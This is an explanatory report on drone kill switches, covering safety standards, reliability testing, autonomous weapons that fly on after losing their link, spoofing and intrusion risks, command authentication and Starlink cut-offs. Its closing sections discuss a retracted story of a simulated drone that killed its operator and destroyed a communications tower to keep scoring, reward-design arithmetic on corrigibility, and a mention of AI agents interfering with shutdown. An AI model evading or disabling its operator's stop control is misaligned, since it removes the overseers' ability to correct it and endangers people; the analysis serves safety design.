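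PX4's basic geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. Version 2.0 adds an inner boundary where the drone can hover or turn back, and reserves termination for the outer one. The gap between the two boundaries must be at least as wide as the drone's stopping distance, which is 37.5 metres at 15 metres per second with a gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Wind and position errors increase the width needed. PX4 doesn't check whether the operator has left enough room, and the inner boundary stays off until the operator sets a width for the gap.

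Other protections are off by default too. An operator can set PX4 to terminate the flight at the geofence, but this will not work unless the operator also changes a second setting, which blocks termination because triggering it by accident is so dangerous. An operator who has changed only the first setting may wrongly believe that PX4 will terminate the flight at the geofence.

PX4 can also limit flight time, which would help against a long escape like the one in Latvia. When the time is up, PX4 sends the drone home. The limit is also off by default, and it would do little on a drone that no longer follows its autopilot. A separate timer that cut the engine after half an hour would have limited the Latvian drone to about 35 km at its usual speed, plus any glide.

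The autopilot can also send the drone home when it has only enough battery left for the trip. This protection never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time, and PX4 gives no warning when that happens. On some drones, the default battery capacity setting leaves the autopilot without an estimate, so an operator has to test the function as well as turn it on.

Engineers at test ranges can use an autonomous flight termination system, an onboard unit that tracks the vehicle and ends the flight without a radio command if the vehicle breaks preset limits. The Range Commanders Council requires the unit to have at least two independent sources of position, with no gap in the data longer than 3 seconds. The survey drone would fly 45 metres in that time. The unit can replace the radio command only if the range approves this for the specific mission and vehicle.

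CEN's draft allows automatic termination to rely on satellite navigation if the receiver uses more than one constellation, such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. This protects against the failure of one constellation, but less against a jammer, because GPS and Galileo use overlapping frequencies. If the drone loses its position, it may estimate its movement from onboard sensors for a limited time. After that, unless the position returns, the automatic stop must switch itself off to avoid terminating the flight in the wrong place, and only a person can then stop the drone.

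### What the standards demand

Both standards are meant to ensure that a fault that makes a drone go rogue doesn't also disable its kill switch. RCC 319, from the Range Commanders Council, requires the termination system to have its own power source and to keep working if any other system on the vehicle fails. No single failure may prevent the termination system from firing, with a few exceptions such as a shared antenna.

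A drone with an autopilot can meet this requirement with one independent termination system and a backup termination command sent through its ordinary controls. The independent system must have priority, and the ordinary controls must not be able to override it. This is cheaper than installing two complete termination systems, but the backup uses equipment that may already have failed.

The Council also requires that a signal reaching the drone from nearly any direction be at least 16 times as powerful as the minimum for reliable operation. This helps if an out-of-control drone turns its antenna away from the transmitter. For most ranges, the Council allows the system up to a quarter of a second between the start of the command and the start of the termination, and it tells ranges to count this delay in the total stopping time.

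Sweden's Esrange Space Center also applies RCC 319, with minor changes, according to *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*, a guide from SSC, the company that runs the range.

EN 4709-006 covers two European classes of drone, C5 and C6. Makers will be able to use it to show that a drone meets EU rules, but they may choose another way. The final version, which CEN put to a formal vote in April 2026, may differ in some details from the 2023 draft.

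If only a person can trigger the switch, the draft requires a transmitter, receiver and frequency band separate from those of the ordinary controls. A maker can instead send both the flight controls and the stop command over each of two separate links. The switch on the ground needs a guard against accidental use. Once someone presses it, the drone must stop propelling itself forward and complete the termination without further help from the pilot.

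The draft gives 3 seconds as a typical time for recognising a failure and reacting to it. EASA's planning method allows 1 second, and the survey drone would travel another 30 metres in the extra 2 seconds. CEN excludes computer security from the standard, so a switch that meets every requirement could still accept an intruder's commands.

### How many tests prove a kill switch

RCC 319 requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. A switch with that reliability fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. The confidence figure deals with luck, because a poor switch can pass a short series of tests. The testers need a run of successes so long that a switch just short of the standard would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

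0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999)

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 2,995. If one test fails, the testers need about 4,740 in total, with no more failures.

| Reliability to prove at 95% confidence | Successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

The draft of EN 4709-006 requires testing the switch 10 times on the ground and 20 times in flight. Thirty successes alone demonstrate a reliability of only about 0.905. A switch that failed once in 100 uses would pass all 30 tests 74% of the time. The tests are still useful because they include the drone's greatest operating distance and its highest and lowest speeds, where a weak radio is most likely to fail.

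The maker does not have to destroy 20 drones in the flight tests, because it may record the termination signal without letting it cut the power. This makes many more tests affordable. But recording the signal cannot show whether a relay sticks or the motors keep turning, so CEN also requires the ground tests to use the complete system.

A company with a large fleet could run thousands of kill switch trials. Zipline, which delivers goods by drone, reports more than 9,000 test flights a week. If each one included a safe trial of the switch, the company could complete 2,995 trials in less than three days. Flights in which nobody triggers the switch don't count as trials.

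A long series of trials can miss faults that appear only in harsh conditions. The Range Commanders Council therefore accepts that a system meets the 0.999 requirement if it follows the council's design rules and passes component tests and a check of the whole system before flight. To qualify a design, testers put its electronics through at least 24 temperature cycles, from −34°C or colder to 71°C or hotter. They also shake the components for at least three times as long as in the routine test of each unit. This approach is practical for equipment that a range might use only a few times, but the 0.999 figure then depends on engineering judgement as well as counted successes.

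Redundancy reduces the number of trials needed to show that a kill switch system is reliable. If two switches fail independently, each can fail about 3.16% of the time and both will fail together only about once in 1,000 uses. Showing with 95% confidence that they fail together no more often than that takes 47 successes in a row for each switch, or 94 in total.

The saving disappears if the switches share a cause of failure. Suppose a common battery connection disabled both switches once in 500 uses. The pair would then fail at least twice as often as the standard allows, but all 94 tests would miss the fault about 83% of the time. Engineers have a better chance of finding it by tracing the wiring and disconnecting each shared part in turn.

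## Weapons designed to keep going without a link

An enemy with a jammer can bring down every drone that stops when its link fails, without having to find the drones first. Armed forces therefore want attack drones that keep flying when jammed. But the operator of such a drone may not be able to stop it either, at least while the jamming lasts.

The war in Ukraine has made this tension urgent. Drones fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the one critical weakness these drones share. When it fails, most crash or drift off course. Operating a drone over a link also requires a crew, typically three to six people for a strike by one small drone, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors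 and a commander who approves the attack.

### After the link fails

The most modest solution is onboard guidance for the last stretch of an attack. The operator picks a target on the screen, and software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. After this lock-on, the operator may still be able to call off the attack if the link works and the software accepts the command. But the link often fails at about this point, because the drone is descending behind trees and hills and getting closer to the enemy's jammers. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to arrive. If the link fails at lock-on, the operator can't call off the attack during those 20 seconds, even if the target turns out to be an ambulance.

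Navigation without satellites lets a drone cross areas where jamming blocks satellite signals. The drone compares its camera's view of the ground with stored images, or estimates its position from motion sensors. Someone still chooses the destination before launch, but on a long flight the operator may lose the ability to change it hours before the drone arrives. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and loses its link 500 km from the target will keep flying for 2 hours 47 minutes, and a ceasefire could begin in that time.

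With fully autonomous search, the operator gives the drone an area and a description of what to attack, and the software picks the target. It is unclear how far armies have got with this. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same analysis says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Target recognition and navigation aids are already routine there. If a search drone carries no radio, like the one whose wreckage investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia, the operator has no control over it after launch.

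The table uses invented but plausible speeds and flight times.

| Drone | When the operator loses the power to call it off | Assumptions | Flight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes in on a target the operator chose | When the link fails, often near the target | 500 m to go at 25 m/s | 20 s |
| Flies a set route without satellites | When jamming or distance cuts the link | 500 km to go at 50 m/s | 2 h 47 min |
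| Searches for targets and has a radio | When the link fails | Link fails 10 min into a 30-min flight | Up to 20 min |
| Searches for targets and has no radio | At launch | 30-min battery | Up to 30 min |
| Steered through a fibre-optic cable | When the cable breaks | 50 m up, and the motors then stop | About 3 s |

A drone that flies on without a link isn't rogue as long as it does what its operator wants. It becomes rogue if its software picks the wrong target, or if the commander changes the plan and can't send it the new one.

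### Fibre-optic cables

Radio jamming cannot disconnect a fibre-optic drone, because its commands and video travel as pulses of light through a thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. The fibre is commonly 10 to 20 km long. Russian forces began to use these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

Light travels through 20 km of fibre in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the delay is negligible. The picture also stays clear close to the ground, where radio links are worst. The operator can therefore watch the target until the drone hits it, and steer away if it turns out to be the wrong one.

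That control ends if the cable snags on a tree or snaps. What the drone does next depends on its settings. If the motors stop at once, a drone 50 metres up hits the ground in about 3 seconds. If the autopilot holds the last throttle setting, as it did at Goodwood, the drone flies on, and one with onboard guidance could finish the attack.

Fibre also can't replace autonomy at long range. The spool leaves less weight for the battery or the explosive, and no small drone can carry 500 km of fibre. Fibre suits the area near the front, where jamming is heaviest and distances are short.

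### How late an operator can break off a dive

Makers of some loitering munitions advertise an abort function. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, says its "wave-off" function lets the operator break off an attack and choose another target. Israel Aerospace Industries offers a similar function on its larger Harop. Sales brochures generally list a weapon's range and endurance, but not how late the operator can abort, how long the command takes, or what the weapon does if the link fails during its dive. Independent researchers rely largely on the same public material. In a 2023 study of 24 loitering munitions, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that growing automation makes it uncertain how much control operators really have.

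Physics sets a limit even where makers publish none, because a diving munition needs room to pull up:

height lost = (speed² ÷ turning acceleration) × (1 − cos of the dive angle)

The munition from the earlier example dives at 60 metres a second. If it dives at 45 degrees and can turn at twice the acceleration of gravity (19.6 metres per second squared), it loses 54 metres of height before it levels off. It descends at 42 metres a second in the dive, so it has to start pulling up at least 1.3 seconds before it would hit the ground. In a vertical dive, it would have to start at least 3.1 seconds before.

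The operator also needs time to recognise a mistake and react, typically 3 seconds according to the European draft standard. If the command then takes 1 second to arrive, the sign of the mistake has to be visible 5.3 seconds before impact in the 45-degree dive, when the munition is still about 320 metres away. On a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a person at that distance is less than two pixels across. Zooming in to a 10-degree view raises that to about 11 pixels, which might be enough to see that somebody is there but probably not to tell a soldier from a farmer.

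An abort function is therefore most useful early in a dive, or when the error is large, such as a bus driving in front of the target. The operator would get a clear view of a face too late to abort. If jamming cuts the link at the start of the dive, the function is useless for all 10 seconds.

### Whether to let weapons fight without communications

Supporters of autonomy argue that a weapon is of little use if it stops whenever the enemy jams it. ARI concedes that in jammed areas, autonomy determines whether a drone continues its mission or "goes inert". CSIS adds that waiting has a downside, because Russia learns from every engagement, and urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises.

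Two further points favour the supporters. First, armies have always used weapons they cannot call back. An artillery shell may fly for about a minute after firing, three times as long as the homing drone in the table. Second, a drone without autonomy may come down on a house with its warhead live if its link fails, whereas a drone that can still guide itself is more likely to hit the target its operator chose.

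The comparison to an artillery shell works for a drone that homes in on a target someone has just picked, because a person chose the target and only the delivery is automatic. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for a target, because the operator knows only the search area and the target description, while a gunner knows roughly where a shell will land.

Opponents worry mainly that the software will choose targets badly. ARI points out that older systems such as the Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace an error to its cause. Newer software learns from examples, and its accuracy can fall without warning when the surroundings differ from those examples. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, for instance, would do poorly over Russia or Germany. It could report a wrong target with high confidence, and no operator would be connected to question it.

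An enemy can make such errors more likely by jamming the link to the human operator while using decoys to fool the software, so the lost link and the software error need not be independent. ARI wants makers to document known failures and suitable uses before the government buys a system, since commanders can do little about software weaknesses once the weapon is in service.

### Limits on time, area and target

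One compromise is to let a weapon act alone, but only within limits set before launch. A commander might allow it to attack only tanks, in one valley, for the next 15 minutes. These limits rely on different things, and some are more dependable than others.

A time limit needs only a clock, which jamming does not affect. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and shuts down after 15 minutes can travel at most 18 km from its launch point, plus any glide. But the limit does nothing about a mistake in the first 15 minutes.

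An area limit works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Suppose a drone navigates without satellites and its position error grows by 2% of the distance flown. After 20 km it could be 400 metres off, flying over a village outside the boundary while calculating that it is still inside. To allow for this, the operator would have to move the boundary in by 400 metres on every side. A search area 2 km square would shrink to 1.2 km square, or 36% of the original area.

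Limits on target type depend on the recognition software. Say it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank, and the errors are independent. If the tanks have left and the drone sees 100 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%

Without a working link, an operator can't reject the software's match, so the drone attacks. Software that is right 99.5% of the time can therefore be dangerous in a place with many civilians and no real targets.

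The limits also depend on what the commander knew at launch, which goes out of date. A car at 15 metres a second covers 27 km in half an hour, so an empty valley may not stay empty. In 5 minutes the same car covers 4.5 km, and the commander could plausibly check the roads that far out. A short time limit therefore makes the other two limits more reliable.

Together, the limits are a reasonable safeguard when the targets are warships at sea or tanks in open country, but a poor one in a city. They also don't prevent an attack on a target that should never have been on the list. The drone in Zaporizhzhia flew at the petrol station its senders wanted to attack, so it could have obeyed every limit and still killed the three civilians.

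### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on such weapons. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it guides itself to them and nobody can recall it.

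Both types must complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it has to end the attack itself. The directive gives no maximum time or area.

| Weapon | Likely category | Requirements for stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic munition steered by hand | Outside the directive, which excludes munitions guided manually by wire | None in the directive |
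| Drone that homes in on a target the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | End the attack or get operator input if it cannot finish within the set time and area |
| Drone that searches and chooses for itself | Autonomous | The same, and senior officials must normally approve it before development and again before use |
| Air-defence system that fires under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | The same, and operators must be able to end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs |

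Only the last category has to let a person step in during an attack, because its definition includes the ability to intervene. The directive also adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that it should be possible to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone with no radio could satisfy that only through onboard checks, which may not detect that the behaviour is unintended.

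The 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits this explicit rule. The practical difference may be small, because a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval. But that decision is now left to reviewers, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

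Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the area limit, which the 2012 version lacked, but criticised the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about its meaning. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the department applies the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed one, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

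The department may have replaced the directive's 2023 wording, so it is worth checking for a newer version. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* still described the update as pending.

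The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. The White House wants to ensure, too, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. Read literally, that counts against stop on silence, since an adversary could then disable a drone by jamming its link. It would also rule out a kill switch that the drone's maker could use without the government's approval.

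Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, worries that a hurried update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy will weaken the rules that restrict where a weapon can operate and allow for termination (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In his letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops, and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such attacks.

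CSIS also wants the update to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, not only the drones themselves. If the error is in that software, using a kill switch to stop one drone may only lead the software to send another.

### The UN talks

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The article does not require every weapon to have a link, and few people would read it as banning artillery, whose shells generally cannot be recalled after firing. But if nobody is monitoring the attack, a mistake may never become apparent to anyone who could stop it.

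Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for new rules that go further, banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting where, for how long and against what the others may operate. It also wants human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation", which would be hard for a search drone with no radio to meet. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular weapons, accepted limits on targets, duration and area in its 2023 report, but the report was not binding.

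The talks have moved slowly, partly because any country can block a decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of these weapons. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the expert group adopted a heavily watered-down report in September 2026.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which usually indicate disagreement. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

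States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the result to American and Russian opposition. The decision does not require that an operator be able to interrupt or deactivate a weapon, and because the instrument needs consensus, either country can veto such a requirement later. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold suggests, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

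## Intruders and software that work against the switch

The reliability figures for links and kill switches apply only to faults that happen by chance. An intruder can choose the worst moment, attack the main link and the backup together, and hide the attack from the operator. A drone's own software could in principle also work against a stop command if its training rewarded it only for finishing its task.

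### What an intruder can control

An intruder can deceive the drone about its position, take over its controls, or break into the command centre.

| What the intruder does | Does the kill switch work? | Can the operator trust the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the drone a false position | Yes, if it cuts the motors, but an order to fly home may fail | The map is wrong, though battery and motor readings are usually right |
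| Takes over the ordinary controls | Only if the switch has its own receiver and the autopilot cannot override it | No, if the readings come over the captured link |
| Breaks into the command centre | Only if someone can send the command from separate equipment | No, for any drone the centre runs |

Satellite navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach a drone, and most civilian receivers cannot check who sent them. In an authorised test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried to capture a small unmanned helicopter by spoofing, or sending it false navigation signals, from more than half a kilometre away. The signals made the hovering helicopter's autopilot calculate that it was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot had to take manual control to keep it from hitting the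 ground. The team published the work in 2014.

The pilot's commands still got through, so a kill switch would probably have worked too. But a safety pilot was present during the test and expecting trouble. An operator 50 km away would have had only the height reading sent by the helicopter.

A false position can also lead an operator to choose the wrong kind of stop. The operator may cut the motors because the map shows the drone over an empty field, when it is actually above a street 400 metres away. Ordering the drone to hover is no safer if it uses satellite navigation to hold still, as the helicopter did. An onboard termination unit with two satellite receivers has the same weakness, because one transmitter may be able to give both a false position.

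Defences have improved since 2012. In July 2025 Europe's Galileo network began a regular service that lets receivers check that navigation data came from its satellites. Some antennas can detect when all the signals come from one direction, which suggests a fake because real satellites are spread across the sky. An autopilot can also compare its satellite position with data from its camera or motion sensors. Many drones lack these protections, however, and the comparison must allow for normal sensor errors, so a small deception can go undetected. A Ukrainian official still blamed Russian spoofing for attack drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026.

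If an intruder takes over the drone's ordinary controls, a kill switch with its own receiver and power relay still works, because it cuts the power whatever the autopilot is doing. But the intruder can also send the operator false readings. To know when to use the switch, the operator needs an independent check, such as radar or a phone call from someone under the flight path.

A break-in at the command centre is harder to deal with, because the drone may be working properly. The intruder's commands come from the right place with the right credentials, so the drone obeys them. In 2011 the US Air Force found malicious software on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. It said that the software was built to steal login details and that the crews had flown safely throughout. It also said that the infected network was separate from the flight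 controls, which limited the damage.

Intruders have also falsified operators' screens. In the best-known case, Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while it played back recordings of normal readings. The same technique could hide a rogue drone from operators at a command centre. An intruder could also fake a fault in a working drone so that the operator brings it down.

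The best protection is a second switch whose signal does not pass through the centre's computers. It needs its own transmitter and its own source of position data. A spare laptop on the same network is a poor substitute, because the intruder may already be on that network. The prototype that the Range Commanders Council tested over Iridium had part of this protection, because it sent the safety officer data on the drone's condition independently of the normal data link.

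### Proving who sent the stop command

A kill switch gives an intruder a quick way to bring down every drone that accepts its commands. The Range Commanders Council warned in 2008 that the simple radio systems then in use at test ranges were open to "unauthorized users". Its prototype therefore authenticated and encrypted each command. Authentication, which proves who sent a command, matters more for a stop command than encryption, which hides the contents, because an outsider who learns that the operator is stopping a drone can do little harm with that knowledge.

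In a common form of authentication, the ground station and the drone share a secret key. The station uses the key, the command and a counter to calculate a short code, called a tag, then sends the command, counter and tag. The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the tags match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. The tag shows that the sender has the key, and the counter stops an intruder from reusing a recorded command.

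MAVLink, the message format that PX4 and ArduPilot use, has a 48-bit tag that protects a drone only if the operator turns it on. An intruder without the key who tried 1,000 tags a second would need nearly 9,000 years to try them all. The Army Research Laboratory's switch used one-byte messages, which have only 256 possible values and no room for a tag, so any protection would have to come from the radio.

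Authentication takes very little time. A 30-byte command with its tag takes a tenth of a second to send even at 2,400 bits a second, roughly the speed of the old Iridium link. The survey drone flies 1.5 metres in that time.

The drone's acknowledgement needs a tag as well. Without one, an intruder could forge the acknowledgement, and the ground station would stop repeating the command while the drone flew on. Even a genuine acknowledgement may mean only that the receiver accepted the command, so the operator should also check that the drone is coming down.

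If every drone in a fleet shares one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can stop them all. Giving each drone its own key limits the enemy's control to the drone already captured. A public-key system offers more protection, because the command centre keeps the private key that signs commands and each drone carries a public key that can only check signatures. Taking a drone apart therefore does not give anyone the power to stop the others.

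The stop command should also use a different key from the flight controls. An intruder who stole the flight key could steer the drone but could not forge a stop command or lock the owner out of the switch. The private stop key is safest in a small device with a physical button, because malicious software on the centre's computers cannot press the button. The software could still display a false alarm that leads someone to press it.

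Encryption methods also become less secure over time. The 2008 prototype used Triple DES, which the US standards agency, NIST, no longer approves for encrypting new data. If a drone may fly for 20 years, its maker needs a secure way to replace both the keys and the encryption method.

### A switch that is easy to use and hard to abuse

A computer can check a key almost instantly, but typing a password or getting a second person's approval takes longer. The survey drone's operator had a margin of 6 seconds. If the switch requires a password that takes 5 seconds to type, 1 second is left. If a second person has to approve the stop and that takes 10 seconds, the stop comes 4 seconds too late and the drone reaches the crowd. It is better to do these checks before take-off. If the operator logs in and inserts the key then, the switch needs only a guard against accidental presses during the flight.

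Sharing the power to stop a drone also involves a trade-off. Suppose each keyholder can act in time in 95% of emergencies, and an intruder has a 1% chance of getting hold of any one key. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Who can stop the drone | Chance that the keyholders can stop it in time | Chance that an intruder can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 95% | 1% |
| Either of two keyholders | 99.75% | 1.99% |
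| Two keyholders together | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three keyholders | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement looks best, but the table overstates how good it is. Two people take longer to agree than one takes to act, so the 95% figure may not hold in an emergency that lasts 20 seconds. The chances may not be independent either, because one convincing fake email could fool two keyholders.

The number of people needed to order a stop can depend on how much harm a false stop would do. One person might be able to make a single drone hover, or cut its motors if it does not respond, while an order to drop every drone in the fleet would need two people. An intruder with one stolen key could still destroy a drone, but not the whole fleet. The operator of a drone heading for a crowd could act without waiting for a second person.

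### When a supplier can disable the drone

A drone's maker, or the company that carries its signals, may be able to disable it without the owner's consent. In 2026 SpaceX's satellite network cut off drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

In January, Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones in large numbers, so that operators could steer them in real time over long distances despite jamming. Ukraine had no way to send these drones a stop command, but SpaceX could disconnect the terminals. According to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), the company and the Ukrainian government began with an emergency measure, probably a speed limit. The measure also disrupted some Ukrainian units, and a defence adviser apologised to them. The government then announced that only terminals on an approved list would keep their connection.

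The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) dates the block to 1 February. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, gives 5 February, perhaps because it counts a later step. The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already weakening Russian strikes far behind the front, but did not expect it to end attacks closer to the front. It also wrote that Russia was looking for other ways to connect its drones.

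The supplier's switch helped Ukraine, which was trying to stop someone else's drones, but it depended on an accurate list of approved users. A former aircraft test engineer told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine had about 30,000 Starlink systems. Units had bought many terminals themselves, and some soldiers had avoided registering theirs for fear of losing them. If the list missed 2% of the terminals, SpaceX would cut off 600 Ukrainian ones.

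Disconnecting a drone may not stop it, because a drone with a stored destination can keep flying. A supplier that cuts the link to a healthy drone may therefore also disable the owner's kill switch.

The speed limits that disrupted Ukraine's own drones in October also changed from day to day. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), the limit was 160 km/h on 14 October, fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. The delivery drone from the earlier example, flying at 108 km/h, would have kept its link on the first day and lost it on the second.

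The limits forced troops to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, reported that the limits also hampered drones that intercept Russian attack drones and drones that carry supplies to the front. On 24 October, Ukraine's defense ministry said it was again recording stable connections above 400 km/h.

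Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* that, ten days after the first disruption, Musk and US officials still disagreed about who had ordered the limits. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield and set any limits on its use. A senior US official denied that the president had requested them, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had nothing to do with Starlink's decisions. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

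An operator who loses a link for technical reasons can at least call the supplier. In this case even senators could not establish who had made the decision, and no operator could have resolved it before a drone in flight could do harm.

Cook (2026) wrote in *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* that Ukraine also had no real alternative to the two SpaceX services. By December, Ukraine's allies were seeking satellite systems of their own, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026) in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*.

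An operator with less at stake than a country at war can reduce the risk more cheaply. The contract should state who can restrict the service, on what grounds and with how much notice. Starlink's published terms state that the service is not intended for use with weapons, so an armed drone that depends on it is already at risk of being cut off. A supplier that needs a switch for stolen or defective drones can often block the next take-off instead of disabling a drone in the air. The kill switch should also have a link that the same supplier does not control.

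### The drone that attacked its operator

At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone whose job was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator gave the final permission for each attack, but the drone scored points for destroying sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then made it lose points for doing that, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

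Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that it was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Demarest reported that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such test took place. The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, but its reasoning can be checked with simple arithmetic.

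Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, but the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The drone treats silence as permission, so it can attack all ten if the orders stop coming.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, with no penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, with a penalty of 50 | 100 | −50 | 50 |
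| Destroys the tower, with no penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty discourages the drone from killing the operator but not from attacking the tower. The designers could add a penalty for that too, but the drone would score the same 100 points by flying behind a hill where the orders cannot reach it. They would have to anticipate every way the drone could avoid an order.

It works better to treat the operator's silence as a "no". If the drone needs a fresh "yes" before each attack, it scores nothing after it destroys the communications tower, so it earns the most by obeying the operator. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed the operator's permission, so killing the operator should have gained it nothing. The story makes sense only if the drone could attack without an answer. But requiring a "yes" for each attack would let an enemy prevent every attack by jamming the link.

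Another approach is to replace the points the drone loses by obeying. If it gets 10 points for each attack the operator forbids, it scores 100 whether it obeys or destroys the tower. The amount has to be exactly right. At 8 points, obeying scores only 94, so destroying the tower is still the better option. At 12 points, the drone could score 120 by provoking the operator into forbidding all ten attacks. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this kind of scheme in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found another weakness. Although a system that scores the same either way has no reason to disable its switch, it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

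The score could also count the harm from attacking the wrong target. If the three forbidden sites are really hospitals and each mistaken attack loses 30 points, attacking everything earns 70 − 90 = −20 points and obeying earns 70, so the operator's veto raises the drone's score. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a general version of this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The argument depends on the software being uncertain whether its judgement is correct and on the operator usually being right. If the software wrongly calculates that all ten sites are genuine targets, it again calculates 100 points for ignoring the operator and 70 for obeying.

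Software of this kind learns by trying actions in training and repeating those that score well, so a drone will not necessarily take an action just because it would score highly. It would learn to attack the tower only if attacking a tower had raised its score in training, or if it could plan well enough to work out the advantage for itself. A drone that only compares camera images with a list of targets can neither learn this way nor plan. In experiments on computers, however, AI agents have interfered with being shut down so that they could finish a task.

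### A cut-off outside the software's reach

The War Zone suggested that an "air-gapped" kill switch, one with no wired or radio connection to the drone's other computers, might have prevented the outcome in Hamilton's story. The flight software would be unable to change the settings of such a switch. The switch could have its own receiver and battery, and a relay in the power supply to the motors. Opening the relay would stop the motors, whatever commands the software was sending.

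A relay that cuts power to the motors works even when the software ignores a stop command, whether because of a bug, an intruder or a badly chosen score. It is also easier to test than complex software, because engineers can open it thousands of times and measure how long the motors take to stop, whereas they cannot try every situation the software might meet.

Someone still has to notice the trouble, decide to use the cut-off and get the command through. In Hamilton's story, an air-gapped switch on the drone would have been useless if its signal went through the tower the drone destroyed.

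The software still controls where the drone goes. It cannot open or close the relay, but it can fly the drone out of radio range or low enough for a hill to block the signal.

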